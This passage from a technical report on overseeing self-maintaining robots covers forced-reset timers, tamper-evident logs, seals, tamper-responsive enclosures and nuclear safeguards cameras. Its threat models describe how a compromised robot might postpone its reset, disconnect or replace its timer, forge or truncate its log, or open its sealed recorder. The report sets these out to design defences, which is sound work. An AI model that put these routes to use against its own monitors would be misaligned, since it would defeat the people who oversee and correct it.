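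The argument is convincing for a single board with a clean reset, but it is harder to apply to a robot, where other processors may keep running while the main computer restarts. CIDER requires any device that could interfere with the main processor to reset along with it.

### Lazarus and strong dominance

A separate timer board is a reasonable addition to a $240 computer, but it may be as complex as a cheap sensor it is meant to protect. *The Lazarus Effect* (2020) describes a version for small processors that needs no extra hardware. Lazarus runs the timer inside a protected area that newer Arm processors provide, which ordinary programs can enter only through a few fixed functions. The processor's limits on memory access serve as latches.

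Lazarus also defends against attackers who try to make a device unrecoverable. Malicious software could wear out the storage chip by writing to it constantly, or put the processor into a sleep state in which the timer stops. Ordinary software must therefore use functions in the protected area to write to storage, change power states or adjust the timer. These functions block harmful requests and can reset the device.

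The recovery code may need an update, which would change the device's DICE keys, so the hub would no longer recognise the device. Lazarus solves this with an additional secret, shared by the hub and the device, that lets the device prove that it is the same one and has installed the update.

*The Lazarus Effect* reports that, in tests on a small NXP processor, fetching a ticket every minute used 0.8% of the processor's time. Starting with a boot ticket took about 1.4 seconds longer, and installing a 58-kilobyte update took just under 16 seconds. The latches and the timer share a chip with the ordinary software, so a flaw in the protected area could disable both, whereas CIDER's separate timer would keep counting.

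Larger devices may run software from several companies, and each company may want to recover its own part. *Advanced System Resiliency Based on Virtualization Techniques for IoT Devices* (Röckl, Protsenko and colleagues, 2021) extended dominance to schedulers, the programs that decide which task a processor runs next. A hub has strong dominance over a scheduler if it can choose any code and force the scheduler to run it within a bounded time. It has weak dominance if it can do this only with the cooperation of another hub that has strong dominance over a more privileged scheduler.

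On the warehouse robot, the manufacturer could have strong dominance over the whole computer, and the warehouse could have weak dominance over the program that plans how to stack boxes. The warehouse could then replace that program without restarting the software that controls the arms. In Röckl and colleagues' system, a program's request for more time also includes information about its current state, which could reveal some changes that happen after startup.

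Their prototype relies on about 600,000 lines of trusted code, roughly 26 times as many as CIDER, not counting the software that keeps the companies' programs apart. If attackers take over the trusted code, remote recovery becomes impossible.

### Why recovery was not unconditional

The designers of CIDER and Lazarus promised that the hub could recover a device unconditionally. Al Atiiq and Gehrmann (2024) showed in *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* that this was false. They tested only Lazarus, because CIDER's code was not public, but the two systems depend on tickets in the same way.

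If someone on the network between the device and the hub alters the messages, the device never receives a valid ticket. In the test, the device worked for about a minute, then restarted once an hour without doing anything useful in between. It could not install an update either, because that also required the hub.

The other problem is a software fault that stops the device from fetching tickets. Al Atiiq and Gehrmann demonstrated this with a known flaw in the operating system they ran with Lazarus, although they had to modify Lazarus to expose it. The device again kept restarting. The hub could not distinguish a software fault from a network attack, which matters because the first needs an update and the second needs action from the network's operator.

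The redesign adds a mode for finding out whether the software or the network is at fault when a device can't get a ticket. The device restarts and tries again with separate code. If this works, the ordinary software is probably at fault, and the hub can send an update or other instructions. If it fails, the network is probably at fault, and the device switches to a minimal program that doesn't need tickets. It checks from time to time whether the connection has returned.

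The redesign raised availability during a network attack from 1.66% to 99.95%. *Principles and Solutions for Improved Availability and Code Vulnerability Detection* (Al Atiiq, 2025) reports that, over an hour, the original device operated for 59.83 seconds and the redesigned one for 3,598.31 seconds. But the second figure counts minimal operation as uptime, which in the prototype meant only reading a sensor and storing the measurements. The redesigned device did its full job for about a minute, like the original.

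Minimal operation may be enough for a temperature sensor, but a warehouse robot that can only record its own temperature can't do its job of moving boxes. The improvement also weakens dominance, because a device in minimal mode no longer has to restart when the hub stops sending tickets. Al Atiiq and Gehrmann call this weaker form "best effort dominance".

The dispute is partly about how long a network attack can last. Xu and colleagues assumed that attackers could not block communication indefinitely, and cited figures from the security company Symantec showing that fewer than 1% of certain network attacks in late 2015 lasted more than a day. They also suggested a safe mode for devices that lose their connection, in which a lift, for example, could keep carrying passengers without remote diagnostics. The redesign goes further by testing whether the network is the problem, but neither approach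 lets the hub recover a device it can't reach.

In their 2024 paper, Al Atiiq and Gehrmann knew of no real-world use of CIDER, Lazarus or their own design. They attribute this partly to manufacturers using different hardware and protected areas, so engineers have to adapt the system to each product.

### Resetting a robot that is carrying a load

A sensor can restart at almost any time, but the warehouse robot may be holding a heavy box above someone's head. CIDER lets the device's software check when the next reset is due, so cooperative software can put the box down and restart at a convenient moment. The hub can also issue a short deferral ticket to give the software time to finish. But a forced reset is most needed when the software doesn't cooperate, so the robot's safety can't depend on the software preparing for it.

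The safety controller therefore has to keep running during the reset, and it needs warning beforehand. Many watchdog timers, including the one Lazarus uses, send a signal shortly before they reset the processor. If the safety controller received this signal, it could bring the arms to a controlled stop before the reset. Brakes would then have to hold the arms in place, and the gripper would have to keep hold of the box without commands from the main computer. A robot on two legs would also have to sit down or take another stable position.

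After the reset, the main computer may have the right software but no record of what the robot was doing. The robot may be holding something, and its arms may not be in their usual starting position, so it would have to check both before moving or wait for a person.

### When the robot loses its connection

Metal shelves in warehouses can block radio signals, and a whole fleet may depend on one server. If the server fails for longer than the robots' timers allow, every robot will reset, including those that are working properly. A timer of several days would make this unlikely but would also let malicious software run for several days after the server stopped approving it.

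A safe mode would reduce the disruption. The robot could put down its load, move slowly to a parking place and wait, with its ability to repair itself switched off. The safe-mode software would need a write latch so that the ordinary software could not alter it. Otherwise, a compromised robot could move somewhere without a signal and keep running software of its own choosing. With the latch, a robot that deliberately lost its connection could use only the few functions that safe mode allows.

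Xu and colleagues also assume that the hub is secure. If the robot's main computer could use the key that signs tickets, or an account that can order the server to sign them, it could keep postponing its own reset.

### A robot's physical access to its own timer

The threat models of CIDER and Lazarus both exclude attacks that require physical access. This is reasonable for thousands of scattered sensors, because an attacker would have to visit each one. But someone who takes over a robot's main computer remotely also controls its arms, which can physically reach the timer.

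CIDER's external timer is especially vulnerable because it resets the main board through a wire. If the robot could disconnect that wire during a repair, the timer might run out without resetting anything. Lazarus needs no such wire because it puts the timer inside the processor, but a robot that can replace its whole computer module can also replace the timer inside it.

As with the safety controller, engineers could wire the stop circuit so that the motors run only while the timer is present and has time left. This would not help if the robot could replace the timer with one that always lets the motors run, so the timer would still need physical protection, and people would need a way to check that it was the original.

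## Logs that show whether they have been altered

A forced reset can restore the approved software on the warehouse robot, but people still need to find out what went wrong beforehand. Their main source is the recorder's log, which is good evidence only if it contains the right measurements and a reader can detect any change the robot or anyone else has made to it.

### The ethical black box

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), roboticist Alan Winfield and computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed fitting every robot with the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They argued that without one, investigators could not discover how and why a robot had caused an accident. They called the recorder ethical because they thought it irresponsible to deploy social robots, which interact directly with people, without one.

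Winfield began writing the software himself. His first example, in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), was for a small wheeled robot called e-puck. The software logged the robot's two motors, eight infrared sensors and battery level, along with a code for what the robot was doing, such as turning left.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard that anyone may use for free. In this standard, one record identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person. Another gives the number of stored entries and the times of the oldest and newest. The rest contain operational data, which can include motor commands, the positions the motors reached, sensor readings, camera frames, sound clips, users' commands, and the robot's decisions and the reasons for them.

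The draft suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, camera frames every ten seconds or less often, and users' commands whenever they occur. These intervals may suit a slow social robot, but an arm moving at one metre per second travels two metres between motor readings. Ten readings a second would reduce that distance to 10 centimetres.

Almost all the operational fields are optional, so a recorder could comply with the draft by storing little more than the robot's clock time and a checksum. The warehouse robot's recorder would need a longer list of compulsory fields, including every use of the safety controller's service mode, the serial number of each new part and the hash of each software update. The draft has no fields for these, but it allows manufacturers to define up to 99 of their own.

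The draft offers little protection against tampering. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, which stops the recorder from interfering with the robot but doesn't protect the recorder from the robot. The checksum is non-cryptographic, so it can catch accidental damage but not deliberate changes. In the draft's sample log, an entry stamped 08:40:27 appears between entries stamped 08:40:38 and 08:40:40, evidently a copying mistake. In a real log, an investigator would have to work out whether the clock had failed or someone had moved the entry.

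When the storage is full, new entries overwrite the oldest ones. At ten entries a second, a recorder with room for 30 days holds about 26 million entries. If the main computer could send 1,000 a second, it would replace all of them in just over seven hours. The recorder therefore has to limit how fast it accepts entries, or reserve space that ordinary entries can't overwrite.

The draft standard's limited scope partly explains these gaps. In *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Robohub, 2022), Winfield called the draft incomplete and explained that it covered only the data and their format.

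### Three staged accidents

Winfield and Jirotka's research project, RoboTIPS, tested the recorder in mock accident investigations. In 2022, volunteers acted out an accident involving Pepper, a humanoid robot playing a care robot. The investigators correctly worked out the robot's role in the accident from the scene, the witnesses and the logs. The 2023 case concerned a girl's attachment to a toy robot dog whose behaviour a software virus had changed. The team staged the investigation without acting out the events, and the investigators identified the cause of the dog's misbehaviour.

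The team enacted the third case in a mock warehouse on 21 February 2024. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues describe a worker, Paul, whose powered suit helps him lift boxes. He scuffles with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Later, Paul is working alone when the suit loses power and a box falls on his face. The suit sent 12 measurements a second to a laptop by Bluetooth. Six concerned the muscle sensors and the decisions based on them, and six gave the position, torque and temperature of the elbows.

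The two investigators knew what kind of robot was involved but not the script. They were highly confident about the cause of the second accident, because all the measurements dropped to zero when Paul fell. They were less sure about the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike, but a fault that day had kept the muscle-sensor data out of the log.

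The debriefing revealed that a row of zeros could mean that either the robot or the recorder had failed. Winfield and colleagues therefore recommended a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working. The investigators also wished they had read the log before interviewing the witnesses, so that they could have asked better questions.

The exercises are good evidence that a recorder helps investigators, though the project ran them itself and used small teams. They provide much less evidence about tampering, because the published accounts mention no attempt to alter the recorder, even in the case of the virus.

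### Standards for AI logs in 2026

Version 0.1 of the ethical black box standard appears to be the latest. Winfield planned to publish further versions, but the RoboTIPS project's list of publications, which runs to 2025, contains none. There is no sign that a standards body has adopted the draft or that makers of commercial robots generally follow it.

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging in AI systems of all kinds, is much further along. According to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2025), national standards bodies were to vote on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the standard had reached the final-draft stage, while a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage. The project page of DIN, the German standards body, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), now gives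 the international standard a 2026 date, but StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* lists it as a final draft, so it was either close to publication or newly published in late 2026. iTeh Standards gives June 2027 as the date for the European edition, which is meant to help companies meet their legal duties to keep logs.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, explains that the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 calls for log entries during normal operation, when automatic monitoring detects a problem, and when a person intervenes. The draft covers error details, times, the components involved, and who may read, write or delete entries. Manufacturers can build the logging component in hardware, software or both, and choose their own data format. This flexibility makes sense for a standard that has to cover both chatbots and robots, but it allows the logging program to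 run on the robot's main computer, so compliance alone doesn't ensure that the robot can't alter its log.

### Forward-secure logs

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect a log on a computer that an attacker might later capture. The attacker cannot read entries made before the capture, and cannot change or destroy them undetected. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee formally defined this kind of protection, known as forward security.

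The basic idea needs only a secret key and a hash function. Before the robot starts work, an inspector creates a first key, K₁, stores a copy somewhere the robot can't reach and puts another in the recorder. For each entry Eᵢ, the recorder does three things:

1. It computes a tag, Tᵢ = MAC(Kᵢ, Eᵢ). A MAC, or message authentication code, is a short value that only someone with the key can compute.
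2. It derives the next key by hashing the current one: Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ).
3. It permanently erases Kᵢ.

Anyone with a key can compute all the later ones by hashing it, but can't reverse the hash to recover the earlier ones. The inspector still has K₁, so can derive every key and check every tag.

A toy version with two-digit keys shows the effect. Each entry is the speed of the robot's arm in centimetres per second. The recorder tags each entry by multiplying it by the current key and keeping the last two digits. It gets the next key by squaring the current one and again keeping the last two digits. An intruder takes over just before the recorder tags the third entry.

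| Entry | Speed | Key | Tag | Can the intruder change it undetected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 37 | 44 | No, the recorder has erased the key |
| 2 | 18 | 69 | 42 | No, the recorder has erased the key |
| 3 | 92 | 61 | 12 | Yes, the key is still in the recorder |
| 4 | 14 | 21 | 94 | Yes, the intruder can derive the key from 61 |

To hide the dangerous speed in entry 3, the intruder can replace 92 with 14 and compute a matching tag, 54. Changing entry 2 from 18 to 11 is harder. The correct tag would be 59, but computing it requires the erased key, 69. With the only available key, 61, the intruder gets 71, and the inspector detects the mismatch. (Numbers this small are easy to guess, so a real recorder would use keys of 128 bits or more.)

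The intruder can still delete entry 2. If the log then continues, the inspector will find a tag made with the third key where there should be one made with the second. But if the intruder deletes entries 2 to 4 and writes nothing more, the remaining one-entry log is valid. It looks as if the recorder lost power after the first second of work.

A forward-secure log protects only the entries the recorder wrote before it came under someone else's control. Those entries can preserve evidence of how an intruder got in, but later entries can't be trusted. If the robot's software gains control of the recorder and then causes an accident, the log may contain a false account of the accident with correct tags.

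The recorder must also erase its old keys permanently. Some storage chips leave old data in place when a program overwrites a file, so the keys should be kept in memory that the designer knows how to clear. Anyone with the inspector's copy of K₁ can forge the whole log. If the warehouse and the manufacturer might blame each other for an injury, neither should have the only copy. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the inspector can check them without being able to make them.

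### Hash trees

An inspector may want to check a single entry without downloading the whole log. At ten entries a second, the warehouse robot's recorder writes 864,000 entries a day. In a simple hash chain, each new hash combines the previous hash with the next entry, much as a TPM updates its registers. To prove that one entry belongs to the chain, the recorder has to supply a hash for every later entry. For an entry in the middle of the day, that is about 432,000 hashes, or nearly 14 megabytes at 32 bytes each.

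A hash tree, like the one that protects Spot's disk, shortens the proof by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, the recorder first hashes each one:

A = H(E₁), B = H(E₂), C = H(E₃), D = H(E₄)

It then hashes the pairs and combines the results into a single hash, called the root:

P = H(A ‖ B), Q = H(C ‖ D), root = H(P ‖ Q)

Suppose the inspector already has the root and wants to check E₃. The recorder sends E₃, D and P. The inspector hashes E₃ to get C, combines C with D to get Q, and combines P with Q. If the result matches the root, E₃ is genuine, because any change to an entry would change every hash above it, including the root.

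Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold but adds only one hash to the proof that an entry is included. A tree with 20 levels can hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, which is enough for a full day's log, and each proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, used such trees for logs that keep growing. Proofs from these growing trees can need up to twice as many hashes, because they also contain what the inspector needs to compute the current root. In a log of 80 million events, their prototype needed about 3,100 bytes to prove that any one event was present. The same proof from a hash chain would have needed an average of 40 million hashes.

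Crosby and Wallach also assume less about the recorder, the computer that keeps the log. Forward security relies on the recorder behaving correctly until someone takes it over, whereas they treat it as untrustworthy from the start. The recorder has to send out a signed root after each new event. Auditors can later ask it for proof that an old root and a new one match on all the events both cover. It can't produce this proof if it has changed earlier entries.

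A dishonest recorder could still show one log to the manufacturer and another to the warehouse. The auditors therefore have to compare the roots they receive, and at least one auditor must be honest. They also have to examine the roots, because a recorder that can predict which ones nobody will examine can tamper with the entries behind them.

The warehouse robot could combine the two methods. Its recorder would tag every entry with a changing key and send a root to an outside server once a minute. The roots would total only 46 kilobytes a day, plus signatures. Even someone who later took over the recorder and stole the inspector's key could not rewrite anything older than the last root the server received.

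*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) extends this approach to fleets in which robots, AI planners and people send one another commands. Du and Chen argue that today's logs, which engineers designed for debugging, can't prove who wrote an entry, what order the entries came in or whether any are missing. In their system, the sender signs each message and lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and the record also includes delivery receipts. If a planner's command to a robot disappears, a receipt or a later message may still refer to it, so an investigator can tell that a message is missing and often who sent it.

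Du and Chen tested the system on AI programs solving mathematics problems and on scenarios based on public records of robot accidents. They acknowledge that it can't detect influence outside the recorded messages. For instance, one robot can leave a box in another's path without sending it a message.

### What a log can miss

These methods protect an entry only after the recorder receives it. If the main computer reports that the arm is still when it is moving, the recorder will preserve the false report. The usual solution is a separate sensor tap, a connection that carries a sensor's signal to the recorder without passing through the main computer. The recorder can then store both the signal and the computer's report for an inspector to compare.

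A tap will also copy any false positions that a joint module's firmware sends, so it helps to measure something else too, such as the current in the motor's power cable. If the firmware sends a constant position while the motor draws a changing current, an investigator should examine the joint more closely. The ethical black box also stores the robot's reasons for its decisions. These have no such independent check, so an investigator should treat them as unverified output from the software under investigation.

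The main computer might also send the recorder nothing. A tap on the line that carries commands to the motors makes this harder, because any command that moves the arm also reaches the recorder. Where a tap is impractical, each motor drive can count the commands it carries out and report the total directly to the recorder. If the drive has carried out 5,000 commands and the log contains 4,980, 20 are missing. The main computer must not be able to reset the count.

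Regular sign-of-life entries, like the heartbeat that the exoskeleton exercise led to, distinguish a robot with nothing to log from a recorder that has failed. They also reveal when someone has cut a log short, provided that the recorder sends them off the robot with the number of the latest entry. If the server last received number 612,400 and the log later ends at 598,000, at least 14,400 entries are missing, or 24 minutes of work. A break in transmission alone is weaker evidence, because the robot may have been behind a metal shelf that blocked its signal. Sign-of-life entries also cannot recover data that the recorder never stored, such as the last four minutes of Jeju Air flight 2216.

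A fire or a robot could destroy the recorder completely, and then only a copy stored elsewhere would preserve the log. A root on a server can prove that a surviving copy is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct a day's log from the root's 32 bytes. If each entry takes 200 bytes, a day's 864,000 entries come to about 173 megabytes, which a warehouse network can easily copy. Pictures take up more space. At the frame size in the ethical black box draft's example, a camera that records one frame every ten seconds produces 2.65 gigabytes a day, so 1,000 robots with one camera each would produce more than 2.6 terabytes.

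The recorder could send measurements immediately and hold most of the pictures until the robot is at its charger, giving priority to those from the moments around an emergency stop. The outside server must accept new entries from the robot but refuse its requests to change or delete old ones, because otherwise the robot's software could destroy both copies.

### The privacy of people near the robot

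A robot's log inevitably contains information about people. The ethical black box draft has fields for camera frames, sound clips and the text of conversations. Even without such recordings, the exoskeleton's elbow measurements became evidence in a dispute about whether one worker had pushed another. That evidence favoured Paul, but an employer with the same log could track how fast he worked or how often he rested.

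Winfield and colleagues warn that continuous monitoring by exoskeletons raises significant privacy concerns. According to VDE, the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 addresses such concerns by limiting access to logs, allowing user identities in them only where privacy permits, and reserving long-term storage for entries that companies need for legal or regulatory purposes. According to iTeh Standards' copy of the draft, logging also makes a system more complex and can slow it down.

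Much of the evidence about self-maintenance, such as records of battery swaps, joint positions, part numbers and service-mode changes, reveals little about anyone in the building, so the warehouse could reasonably keep it for years. Camera frames reveal much more, but they may be the only evidence that something blocked the robot's view of a worker. A sensible compromise would be to delete them after a few days unless an accident, a near miss or work on a monitor makes them relevant. Encryption can protect them in the meantime, especially if an investigator, rather than the workers' manager, holds the key.

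Crosby and Wallach show how a hash tree can let a recorder delete log entries and still prove that it deleted nothing important. When an entry arrives, its sender marks it as important or unimportant. A branch of the tree is marked if any entry below it is important, and the hashes protect these marks as well as the entries. The recorder can then delete an unmarked branch, keep only its hash and prove that the branch contained nothing important.

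Deleting unmarked entries works only if the right entries are marked. The robot's main computer would be a poor choice to mark them, because it could leave its own mistakes unmarked and the recorder would then delete them. The safety controller could mark every emergency stop and every use of service mode, along with the camera frames from the minutes before and after each. It would fail to mark some near misses, so people would need a few days to report those before the deletion began.

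## Seals, enclosures and the checking of replacement parts

The warehouse robot's recorder can sign its log and send hashes to an outside server, but both protections depend on a secret key inside its housing. A robot that can turn screws and replace its own parts might open that housing or swap the recorder for another one. Engineers can build housings that show or react to an intrusion. They can also design the machine to verify each part's identity before relying on it.

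### Three grades of protection

Banks and governments have long had to protect devices that contain secret keys. In a standard for devices that secure card payments, ISO (2016) distinguishes three properties, which a single housing can combine. A tamper-evident feature provides evidence that someone has attempted an attack. A tamper-resistant feature, such as a thick steel case, gives passive physical protection. A tamper-responsive feature acts when the device detects an attack, for example by erasing the device's keys.

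The US government's standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, FIPS 140-3, relies on the same ideas. In a draft of it, NIST (2009) defined tamper evidence as an external sign that an operator can observe after the attempt, and tamper response as the device's own automatic action. The final version, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), takes its technical requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, which has four levels of security. A guide from a chip maker, AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), summarises what each level requires physically:

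| Level | Physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating |
| 2 | Signs of any tampering, and a surface that hides the inner workings |
| 3 | A strong or hard case that detects tampering at its covers and doors and immediately erases unprotected keys |
| 4 | Detection and response over the whole case, with protection against deliberately induced faults and abnormal operating conditions |

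A level 3 recorder would react if the robot opened its cover, but the standard doesn't require it to react to damage elsewhere on the case. Level 4 is the safer choice for a robot that carries tools.

None of these levels is "tamper-proof", a term ISO considers unrealistic because enough money, effort and skill can defeat virtually any protection. ISO recommends protection that will deter feasible attacks during the device's working life, given what they would cost and what the attacker could gain. NIST similarly says an attack should cost more than the attacker could gain, and warns that meeting the standard isn't enough to make a device secure. This reasoning applies better to thieves than to robots, because a thief has to buy equipment and risk arrest, while a maintenance robot standing idle overnight already has tools and several free hours. The robot's owners may protect the device better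 by locking the tools away than by giving the device a thicker case.

The payment standard also leaves out denial of service, meaning attacks that only stop a device from working. A bank can accept a card terminal destroying its keys and never working again, since the customers' money is safe. If a robot's safety controller did the same, the robot would lose its monitor. The designer therefore has to decide what the robot does after a tamper response, and stopping is usually best.

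### Seals and the people who inspect them

Seals are the cheapest form of tamper evidence, and an old one. People were worrying about interference with their possessions at least 7,000 years ago, according to American Scientist (2006). Johnston (2005) explains in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* that a seal, unlike a lock, is meant to record that someone got in and may do nothing to stop them.

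Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that tested seals by trying to defeat them, which means getting past them without leaving evidence that an inspector will notice. Johnston and Garcia studied 94 seals in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* and defeated all of them with quick, cheap, low-tech methods. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco extended the work to 198 more seals in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (2002).

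The project later continued at Argonne National Laboratory, another US government laboratory. Argonne's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* covers 244 seals in detail, from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones, with prices that differ by a factor of 10,000. More than half were in use for critical applications, and about 19% had a role in nuclear safeguards. *it's in the way that you use it*, an article in the trade magazine DC Velocity, reports that the team had tested more than 200 seals and defeated every one, often in less than two minutes and with easily available materials. Expensive electronic seals were often among the easiest to defeat.

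These results show what a practised attacker can do but don't measure how often seals fail in use. The seals are at least about 20 years old, and some manufacturers may have improved theirs since. Los Alamos National Laboratory itself cautioned that defeating one seal doesn't mean a whole security programme has failed. The team reported that most of its attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures.

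Many of those countermeasures are changes in how people use seals. The team concluded that the type of seal matters less than how people install and inspect it. An inspector learns little from glancing at a seal and seeing that it is intact. To inspect it usefully, the inspector has to compare it with a record of its number and original appearance, and know what signs of interference to look for.

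A robot could hold its recorder's seal up to its own camera so an inspector in another city could check it, but the picture would pass through the robot's main computer, which the seal is partly meant to guard against. A photograph from a worker's phone would be better evidence. The record of seal numbers also has to be kept where the robot can't edit it.

Checking every robot in a large fleet takes time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study of how countries could check each other's AI data centres, discusses a similar problem with monitoring devices on another party's site. It suggests tamper-evident enclosures, with inspectors routinely examining only a random sample. Sampling works well against widespread tampering but poorly against a single case. If 10 robots in a fleet of 1,000 have opened their recorders, inspectors who check 50 robots at random have about a 40%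 chance of including at least one of the 10. They would need to check about 260 to raise the chance to 95%. If only one robot has opened its recorder, a sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including it.

A broken seal also doesn't show when the robot opened its recorder. If inspectors come every three months, it may have happened at any time since the last visit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which considers similar protection for AI chips, concludes that on-site inspections are limited in how thorough they can be and that the hardware itself should ideally prevent tampering.

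### Housings that destroy their own keys

In the late 1990s IBM built the IBM 4758, a card for ordinary computers with its own processor and memory inside a sealed package. The card reacted to an intrusion without waiting for an inspector. Smith, Perez and colleagues report in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* that it earned the world's first certificate at level 4 of FIPS 140-1, the standard's first version.

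*Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann, Perez and colleagues, 2001) describes a card with sensors that detected attempts to penetrate its package, extreme temperatures, radiation and changes in voltage. If any of these occurred, dedicated circuits set the card's battery-backed memory to zero. They did this without software, which would have been too slow and unreliable.

The card also had flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. The designers couldn't guarantee that a card under attack would have enough power to erase the flash, so the card encrypted the private data stored there with a key kept in the battery-backed memory. Destroying this small key made all of that data unreadable.

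After an attack, a damaged card might still run the same programs, but it could no longer prove that it was a genuine, intact 4758. Smith and Weingart (1998) made this kind of proof a requirement in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, because people at a distance need to know that they are dealing with an authentic program on an untampered device. With the same design, the warehouse robot's recorder could keep writing entries after a break-in, but the outside server would reject its signatures. Each 4758 also generated its own initial secret, so breaking into one card revealed nothing about the others' secrets. Unitree's G1 lacks this protection because every robot has the same fixed key.

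A sealed package traps heat, and Dyer and colleagues found that this limited how fast the components inside could run. A recorder needs little computing power, so it would still work in a sealed package. A robot's main computer, running a large AI model, would be much harder to enclose.

A recorder that detects an intrusion should destroy the key it uses for new entries but keep the old entries readable. With a forward-secure log, an inspector could still check them. The recorder should not destroy its contents, as a bank would want an attacked 4758 to do, because those contents are the evidence. If any intrusion erased the log, a robot could get rid of an unfavorable record by damaging the case.

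The sensors also need battery power for the device's whole life, including while a spare recorder sits on a shelf, because an intruder could otherwise wait for the battery to run out. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a newer kind of enclosure that avoids the need for a battery by deriving the key from its own physical structure.

Such an enclosure contains a physical unclonable function, or PUF, which turns tiny manufacturing variations into a kind of fingerprint. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025) analyses a version in which a foil surrounds the circuit board. The foil has two layers of electrodes between two layers of shielding. Each point where electrodes from the two layers cross has a slightly different capacitance, or ability to store charge. A circuit inside the foil measures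 these values each time the device starts and computes the key from them. A drill that pierces the foil changes many of the values, so the circuit can no longer compute the right key. This protection needs no power while the device is off, and faster sensors protect the device while it is running.

Capacitance also changes with temperature, humidity and age, so the circuit has to tolerate small changes but still detect drilling. It does this partly with stored correction values, called helper data. In a simplified example, the circuit sorts each measurement into a band 10 units wide. One crossing measures 47 at the factory, which is in the band from 40 to 50. The middle of that band is 45, so the circuit stores a correction of −2.

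| Situation | Measurement | After the correction | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the factory | 47 | 45 | 40 to 50 |
| On a hot day | 51 | 49 | 40 to 50 |
| After someone pierces the foil | 63 | 61 | 60 to 70 |

Without the correction, the hot day would have moved the measurement into the wrong band. Someone who reads the correction learns how far the original value was from the middle of its band, but ideally not which band it was in. An error-correcting code then repairs a limited number of wrong bands, so the device fails to compute its key less than once in a million starts, or once in a billion in some designs. If a breach has moved too many crossings into the wrong band, the code can't recover the key.

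The intruder may still be able to measure the undamaged part of the foil and guess the rest. Maringer and Hiller calculated how many crossings are needed to make this as hard as breaking a 128-bit key. In a practical scenario with eight bands (3 bits) per crossing, the minimum is 459. That is 1,377 bits, more than ten times the strength of the key, and so many are needed because error correction uses up some of the information and the intruder may know much of the rest. They also showed that one existing design must either leak information about its key through the helper data or be insecure in some other way.

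They also proved that 1,400 crossings are enough if the breach destroys at least 18% of the measurements when the intruder can read only the sorted values, or at least 36% when the intruder can measure the raw capacitances. These are mathematical results about a model of the foil, so they don't show how a real foil would perform in a robot's torso, next to hot, vibrating motors. An overly sensitive foil would destroy the key of a recorder that nobody had touched.

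*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) counted only four devices on sale with a level 4 rating, the strongest protection. They came from IBM and Private Machines, and the paper found little public information about how either company's devices resist tampering. A related proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), would enclose AI chips with a processor that checks their use. A breach of the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could also blow fuses to disable the chip permanently. A robot's main computer could have a similar enclosure, but the safety controller would have to stop the arms before the fuses blew, because disabling the computer while the robot was carrying a box would be dangerous.

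### Sealed cameras in nuclear plants

International nuclear safeguards are the closest working parallel to a self-maintaining robot with a sealed monitor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries with civilian nuclear programmes don't divert uranium or plutonium to weapons. Operators run and repair their own plants, while the agency's cameras record areas such as used-fuel ponds. The operators have tools, skilled staff and permanent access to the rooms where the cameras are.

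*Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, by Johnston, Warner and colleagues, stresses that domestic and international safeguards are very different, though people often confuse them. In domestic safeguards, a country protects its own material from thieves and disloyal employees. In international safeguards, the country that owns the plant may itself be breaking the rules. A monitor on a robot is in the same position as the inspecting agency's cameras in that plant, because it is housed in the machine it watches.

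The agency's modern cameras sign and encrypt their pictures inside a sealed housing, and a battery keeps them running through a power cut. The operator supplies electricity and keeps the area lit but may not open the housing. The agency's own inspectors or technicians change the battery and collect stored pictures. They check the seal, open the housing, replace what is necessary, test the view and fit a new seal with a new number. One common type is a metal seal about the size of a coin. The agency photographs the unique marks inside each one before it is used. Inspectors later send the used seal back to headquarters, where staff compare it with the photographs, which is the kind of careful inspection that Johnston's results show is needed.

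Operators who need to do work that disturbs a camera, such as moving a crane in front of it, are supposed to tell the agency beforehand so that it can arrange another way to keep watch. If a camera fails anyway, inspectors can often make up for the missing footage by counting or measuring the nuclear material again. Missing records are harder to make up for with a robot, because a person can check afterwards that its camera and joints are in order but can't measure how fast its arm moved an hour ago.

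In Iran, monitoring ended because of the government's actions rather than a fault. Iran had accepted extra cameras under the 2015 nuclear deal, including in workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. From February 2021, it let those cameras keep recording but withheld the recordings from the International Atomic Energy Agency. That June, apparent sabotage at a workshop in Karaj destroyed one of the cameras, and the agency later said that the camera's storage device was missing.

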